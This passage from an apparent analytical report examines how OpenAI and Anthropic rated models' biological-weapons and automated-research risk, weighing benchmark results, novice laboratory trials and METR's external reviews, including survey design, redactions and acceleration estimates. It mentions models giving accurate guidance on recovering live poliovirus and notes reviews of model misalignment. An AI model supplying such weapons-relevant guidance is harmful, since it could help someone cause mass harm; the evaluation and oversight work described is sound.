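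OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for biological risk, one level above GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI found that its o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk only medium because such experts already know a great deal and because non-experts could not use the models to create a threat. OpenAI believed non-experts lacked the hands-on laboratory skill. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* also rates the smaller o3-mini medium.

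In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a web-browsing tool built on an early version of its o3 model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) kept the rating at medium but warned that, on several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. OpenAI expected them to cross the high threshold "in the near future". The card also described the test results as a lower bound, which undermines a rating that depended on the model falling just short of the threshold.

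Two months later OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini were still below High. In June it told the public to expect a change soon, as Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported. The change came on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, said the same about the evidence in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor, could together push a model over the threshold. It used almost the same wording about the evidence for the reasoning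 version of GPT-5. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first "Instant" model that OpenAI treated as High in these areas.

No single test result explains the July decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. It did better than any of them on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below 42%, the median among 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, rated it about level with o3 except on tasks that required gathering information from many sources. It answered four of ten hard questions of that kind correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts who spent three to five hours with the model thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The difference OpenAI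 measured between o3 and ChatGPT agent was small, so the company either should have raised its rating slightly sooner, with o3 in April, or raised it prematurely with ChatGPT agent in July.

### Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic had made a similar move two months before OpenAI. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together. It placed Opus 4, the stronger model, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, like its predecessor Sonnet 3.7. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. It had concluded only that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model. Anthropic also said it had started building the safeguards before it had a model that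 might need them.

Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 included a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model. The group with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the group without it, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times. But the group without the model averaged 25%, and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no model could have reached the threshold, and a result below it would not have been evidence of low risk. Anthropic evidently did not rely on the threshold alone, since it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

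Precautionary activation, as both companies practised it in 2025, reverses the burden of proof. Previously a model kept the lighter safeguards unless tests showed it was dangerous, but Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent got the stricter ones because tests had not shown they were safe. This makes sense when the possible harm is very large and the decisive experiment is slow. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was putting safeguards in place while it continued to invest in studies of novices doing harmless laboratory work. Earlier, when OpenAI released o1-preview, it announced a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory that was not yet finished.

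### The three tests behind the o1-preview rating

OpenAI had no laboratory result, so its claim that o1-preview could not replace hands-on skill rested on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti proposed that such a test supports the claim only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify an error deliberately inserted into a standard laboratory protocol. It is fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, so failing it would have been evidence of limited ability. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, and experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. OpenAI reported the model's score in its system card but did not mention the experts' score.

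The next test, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers knowledge that people usually pick up from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69%, and GPT-4o scored 67%. OpenAI gave no human score, so outsiders could not tell whether 69% was good. OpenAI later reported in the ChatGPT agent card that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on its test of this kind, also made with Gryphon. If the questions were the same, o1-preview had already outscored about four in five PhD experts in September 2024, and so had GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low. If so, either the ratings lagged well behind the models' abilities or the test is a weak measure of danger, and in both cases the test was poor evidence that o1-preview was safe.

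o1-preview clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a set of 41 hard puzzles about combining pieces of DNA, where it scored 39% and they scored 60%. Guessing would have earned 20%. Righetti doubted that this was a decisive failure, because the experts had specialised software that o1-preview lacked, and because a novice could have taken a problem to the model one piece at a time. He also reported that the US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview such software and seen no clear effect on this test, which weakens his first reason. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a comparison of 27 models on eight tests, shows that the best models have since beaten the expert score on Cloning Scenarios without any tools.

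Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He credited the company with publishing enough for an outsider to check. On his analysis, the o1-preview determination was unsupported, because two of the three tests failed his standard and the third was a doubtful measure of how much the model helps a novice.

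### Models against virologists

In 2025 SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, which was designed to be much closer to the work that the thresholds are about. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and asks what happened or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

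To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas where they claimed the most expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%. Scores are low partly because the version used for the baseline requires people to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. It came out in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

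These scores appeared at about the time OpenAI placed o3 below High. They do not overturn that determination, because the test covers only standard techniques with peaceful uses, and SecureBio cautions that it does not measure how hazardous a model is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the test in November 2026, describes it as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. But after these results, a developer could no longer rule out the threshold by arguing that models lacked the practical advice a novice would need from an expert.

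In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing assessments had understated the danger. They said assessors wrongly assumed that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill people gain by practice and cannot easily put into words. They also said assessors used tests that overlook how much AI can help people, including those who already have some skill. To challenge the assumption about tacit knowledge, they described a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry to make explosives for an attack in 2011. They then questioned three models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

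If they are right, the below-threshold determinations of 2024 were wrong as well as poorly supported. But their evidence does not establish this. It consists of conversations that specialists conducted and graded, so it shows only that accurate instructions were available to someone who knew what to ask. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but not how many others fail. Earlier reviews had reached the opposite conclusion with a similar gap in their evidence. A previous RAND study, in which teams planned attacks with and without AI, found no measurable change in risk from the models of the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also found little added risk beyond what the internet already offered, and noted that harm requires someone to make and release something physical.

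Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight AI companies' biology tests in June 2025. They argued that a poor result is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. By then models had reached or passed expert level on most of the published tests, so those tests could no longer provide reassurance. The remaining tests were described in too little detail for outsiders to interpret. None dealt properly with physical skill and access to a working laboratory, the two obstacles sceptics consider most important. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in its precautions over Opus 4. They expected that only experiments with people doing physical work would change many sceptics' minds.

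### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report such an experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that model the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

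The trial used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. They included o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available for about the last two weeks. The trial therefore tested several models whose ratings are in dispute. The comparison group also fits OpenAI's 2021 baseline well, since people in 2021 had search engines and videos but no capable chatbots.

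The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is very wide. Given the internet group's 6.6% rate, AI could have cut the completion rate to under 2% or raised it to about 17%.

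Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55% without AI. That difference was just short of statistical significance in the full group but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In a model that pooled all the tasks, which they built after seeing the results, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

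The trial was much less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had also expected far more success than occurred. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

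Hong and colleagues describe the smaller laboratory studies as either very short or pilots with ten or fewer participants. Their own trial used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by late 2026. They warn that it does not estimate the worst case, partly because specialised biology tools have improved since.

Novices benefited far more from models of the same generation on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight biology tests, with or without models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. With AI, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts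 scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

### Why the evidence disagrees

Some of the disagreement comes from who asks the question. A virologist who writes a test item has already identified the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. Novices have to do this themselves, and they may not recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. This elicitation gap comes from the users, so it could shrink without any change to the model if people become better at using AI. In the laboratory trial, though, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

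The trial only partly supports the usual explanation, that laboratory work takes hands-on practice. Growing cells without contaminating them is often cited as a skill that people learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to do it, and AI seemed to help most on that task. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that assessors overrate tacit knowledge. Assembling DNA went badly for a different reason. It required the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong. On that task, the novices did not get the accurate guidance that Brent and McKelvey obtained in their own conversations. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

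The trial also measured AI's effect on the average novice, but a threshold about weapons concerns the rare person who is determined, has money and will keep trying for a year. OpenAI's outside experts made this point about ChatGPT agent, identifying the real threat as a resourceful novice who persists. An average over 77 paid volunteers working for eight weeks could miss a large effect on a few such people. However, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and let people work on the stages separately. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that and make the stages work together, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help with this.

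The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict largely because they answer different questions. Tests against experts show when a developer could no longer justify ruling out that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had largely reached that point by September 2024, when o1-preview matched experts on the protocol test and OpenAI had no laboratory result to counter that finding. Trials with novices help show whether a model had actually crossed the threshold, and there is still no good evidence that one had by the summer of 2025. OpenAI acted about ten months late by the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4, but earlier than it had to under a standard that required demonstrating expected harm from novices.

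### The outcome for each determination

No biology determination in this group counts as overturned, because nobody has shown that novices could do the dangerous work with the same model. The laboratory trial is a serious check but a weak one, since it could easily have missed a twofold effect. It applies to o1-preview and deep research only if we assume that they would not have helped novices more than the newer models in the trial did.

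| Determination | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1 at medium (2024) | Unsupported when made; later held up, weakly | The tests did not show that the model would fail to help novices. Newer models then had no clear effect in the laboratory. |
| Deep research at medium (February 2025) | Unsupported when made; later held up, weakly | OpenAI described a lower bound as "on the cusp" of the threshold. |
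| o3 and o4-mini below High (April 2025) | Unsupported when made; later held up, weakly | o3 outscored most virologists, but people who could use both models did not clearly do better in the laboratory. |
| Claude Sonnet 4 below ASL-3 (May 2025) | Held up, weakly | The AI group could use it alongside stronger models and showed no clear gain. |
| Claude Opus 4 not ruled out (May 2025) | Unresolved | The trial included it but could not exclude a meaningful effect. |
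| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 treated as High (2025) | Unresolved | OpenAI acted without claiming that either had crossed the threshold. |
| GPT-5.3 Instant not treated as High (2026) | Unresolved | It is newer than every model in the trial. |

The o3 determination has been checked most directly but is still the hardest to judge. Its rating depended heavily on one of four biology tests, as METR had pointed out when it reviewed gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI originally scored o3 at 43% on the open-ended protocol questions, one point above the median expert. It later lowered the figure after removing questions whose answers the model could have found online. The correction supports OpenAI's conclusion, but a rating that one percentage point can call into question needed better evidence than a multiple-choice test or a protocol quiz could give.

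For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, "unresolved" is not a criticism. Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out the threshold, and the trial's interval shows that eight weeks of laboratory work still could not rule it out for mid-2025 models. The interval does make a very large effect unlikely. A fivefold increase in completed laboratory work, for example, lies well outside it, although Anthropic's fivefold figure applied to written plans.

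The weak passes also cover only what novices could do with these models and ordinary internet resources in the summer of 2025. Better sequence-analysis tools have appeared since, and o3 combined with them might avoid the errors that hindered novices in assembling DNA. In that case, the April 2025 determination would no longer hold.

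## Outside reviewers with access to company data

Outsiders could check the biology determinations by organising a laboratory trial, but they cannot do the same for automated AI research because most of the relevant evidence belongs to the company: scores on private tests, records of how staff use the models, and the performance of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic gave some of this material to METR, the non-profit behind RE-Bench, which used it to re-examine two of Anthropic's determinations. METR agreed with the February determination but thought the evidence for it was inadequate. It thought the August determination might already have been wrong when Anthropic published it.

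### Saturated tests and a staff survey

Anthropic worries that AI able to do research by itself could speed up progress in weapons or AI enough to upset the balance of power between countries or cause humans to lose control. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company rated this risk "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not at or very close to fully automating research. It examined only AI research, the field it knows best, and treated that as an early proxy for other fields.

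Anthropic could no longer rely on its tests to show that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, or 47%, compared with a 50% cutoff Anthropic had used on a similar set a year earlier. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in a private machine-learning collection. Another collection imitated the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. By Anthropic's own standard, the test no longer ruled out equivalence, though the score does not show that the model was as good as such a researcher.

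That left a survey of 16 Anthropic technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

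### METR's objections to the survey

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its later conversations with respondents. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected most strongly to the answer options. The lowest probability option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have picked the same answer. If all 16 had seen a 40% chance of an automated researcher within three months, which is not a very low risk, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

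Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries, and it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. If as many as five people misread the question, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction, and Anthropic did not look for those mistakes.

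One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that "none of the participants" was wrong and that the accurate summary was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. It expected Anthropic to correct the point, so it wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that assumed the correction. METR advises readers to use the original.

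The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. The threshold appeared in its title, staff read in the opening sentence that the survey was a main input on ruling that threshold in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a field where staff could enter any percentage.

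### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, because it had found that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

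The slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on how AI affects developers' speed. The misjudgement matters more here, because the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down their own work even after they had just finished it. Anthropic asked its staff the harder question of what other people might get a model to do in three months, with software nobody had written yet. METR was especially sceptical of forecasts like this from people who had not spent much time with the model.

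The developers in the trial overrated AI, and if Anthropic's researchers did the same, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing one of them than they thought. But the trial measured only whether people notice AI's effect on their speed. It gives no reason to think that people also overestimate what a model could do with better tools, and the hacking reruns described earlier suggest that experts can easily underestimate this. The survey respondents also disagreed widely about how much the model raised their productivity. Anthropic reported estimates from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

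### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Some of the private material, such as examples of the model's mistakes and Anthropic's analysis of how staff used it, helped persuade METR, but it still considered outside evidence necessary. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field in the months after release.

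So the February determination was unsupported when Anthropic made it, but it later held up. METR's check was fairly good because METR had estimated how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete and had also seen private data. However, much of the evidence that convinced METR did not exist in February. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

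METR remained uncertain about one step in Anthropic's argument, that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation if it ran every experiment, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's next version of the threshold focused on this kind of acceleration.

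### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Anthropic described the dangerous level of ability in several ways within about a year, and a model could meet some descriptions but not others.

| Date | Where the wording appears | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The model can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A higher level covered dramatic acceleration of AI progress. |
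| February 2026 | Staff survey on Opus 4.6 | The model has a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. |
| February 2026 | Main argument of the Risk Report | The model can "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains". |
| February 2026 | Recommendations for the whole industry | The model can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. |
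| July 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in Cotra's paraphrase | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. |

The paraphrase in the last row comes from Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy since February.

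The February determination can be judged only against the thresholds as worded in February. Two of those wordings concern replacing a researcher or automating research completely, and the determination held up on both. The recommendations also mention dramatic acceleration. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet that condition either, but nearly all its evidence was about replacing researchers. Its one indicator of acceleration was a comparison of successive models over time, from which it judged, with low confidence, that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". This part of the determination is unresolved because the recommendations don't specify how much acceleration counts as dramatic.

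The July wording is more precise, which makes a determination easier to score in principle, but much harder for an outsider to score in practice. The older thresholds described a model, so an outsider who can use the model can test it. The July threshold describes the speed of Anthropic's research, which can't be measured by testing a released model because it depends on the company's unreleased models and on what its progress would have been without AI.

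### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026, covering the models it had on July 15, including one called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted Anthropic's warning that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

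The new threshold depended on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public position was that the speed-up was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version of the report, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators that Anthropic tracked. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

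The public statement was literally consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of AI research that precisely. Readers of the public sentence would have assumed that Anthropic was safely short of the threshold, when the private version showed that it was close and might have passed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. The review therefore supports Anthropic's August claim about risk but casts doubt on its claim about capability.

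### Measuring the acceleration

METR published a separate study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it data on training, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending on October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

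METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa attributes the conclusion to most, but not necessarily all, of the METR staff who worked on it.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taken at face value, this interval means the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it, which fits METR's use of the word "plausible".

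But the interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied its methods of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 is misleading. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, and only the second supports the view that Anthropic was near its threshold.

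The estimate also depends on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and including recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. He added that, from the released models alone, one could argue that a single large jump had occurred and the pace had otherwise not changed. He also reported that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

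These results cast some doubt on a supporting claim in Anthropic's February report, that progress had been relatively steady. METR's analysis places the start of the faster period in October 2025, four months before the report. Anthropic can fairly answer that four months of data was too little to reveal a change and that it had said its confidence was low, but a reader who took "steady" as reassurance would still have been misled.

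### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

A twofold speedup can be measured against Anthropic's past pace or against how fast it would be moving today without AI. Benzinga's account of the August report compares against work done without AI. The July threshold, as Cotra paraphrases it, compares current progress with an earlier rate and treats whether AI is a plausible cause as a separate question.

Anthropic could meet the numerical part of its own threshold and still truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice its old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times the old rate because of other improvements. AI would therefore be making progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be.

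The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping substantially by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast, and a correct one would show a larger acceleration. But the fastest sustained rate may have been higher than METR's average, which would make the acceleration smaller. AECI also measures well-specified tasks with clear answers, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall.

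Faster researchers are also confused with faster progress. Cotra argued that researchers must speed up far more than twofold to double the rate of progress. In her model, a system's capabilities are the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. Faster AI research improves only the methods, so these would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the labour, so researchers must work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra put the figure nearer 10 by late 2026, because the easier discoveries had already been made.

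The same arithmetic applies to the February survey. A median productivity gain of 100% is equivalent to doubling labour, so methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2) and overall progress would rise by only 20% to 30%. Opus 4.6 would then also have fallen well short of the July threshold. This is weak evidence because it relies on staff judging their own productivity, which METR's trial showed people can get badly wrong. Anthropic staff later reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own estimate, but that report is weak evidence for the same reason. METR also thought factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If so, the faster progress around the release of Opus 4.6 would not by itself show that Anthropic had met the threshold that early.

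### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. In early November, the company stated in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR published its findings on November 5. The next day, Cotra used METR's report and the text of the policy to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

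Anthropic amended the filing on November 10 to say it had met the threshold. It attributed this conclusion to its overall pace of progress and the abilities it expected future models to have, not to anything its current models had shown. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to progress that Anthropic observes or expects. It is also a sensible precaution, because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling may respond too late.

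Under Anthropic's explanation, the August determination still stands, at least formally, because a company can expect something in November that it did not expect in July. To judge that determination properly, a reviewer would need to know how fast Anthropic was progressing in July and what it then expected of its next models. The public sentence about a factor of two covered only the current speed. METR found only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, so the August determination is unsupported but not overturned. If METR's suspicion is correct, almost four months passed between July 15 and Anthropic's acknowledgement.

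### Who controls the review

METR depended on Anthropic for access and had to accept conditions on what it published. These varied from one review to the next.

| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research in the February report | Private documents, survey questions and correspondence | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit METR's summary |
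| Misalignment in the August report | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Automated research in the August report, and the acceleration study | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence from the acceleration study |

The September review was a short summary for the model's system card. METR (2026) wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell from that text what, if anything, Anthropic changed. The October review of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, was more independent but drew on less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and made only minor changes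 after Anthropic's comments.

A right of veto is worrying even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. As a partial safeguard for the February report, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. The published February review was also openly critical, which suggests the veto did not prevent METR from reporting serious problems. METR has said it wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information.

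Redaction did more to limit what outsiders could learn. METR's reviewers wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic replied that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate and arguably also about safety, since an account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

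As a result, readers have to take much of METR's case on trust. The missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently, but would need Anthropic's permission to see it.

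Anthropic also had a large say in who reviewed its work and which parts they covered. METR did not examine the chapters on chemical and biological weapons in the February report, and it said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research is an early proxy for those fields. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He urged the Trust to request one next time. After METR's findings appeared, he called on Congress to subpoena the full version.

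## What later models show about earlier determinations

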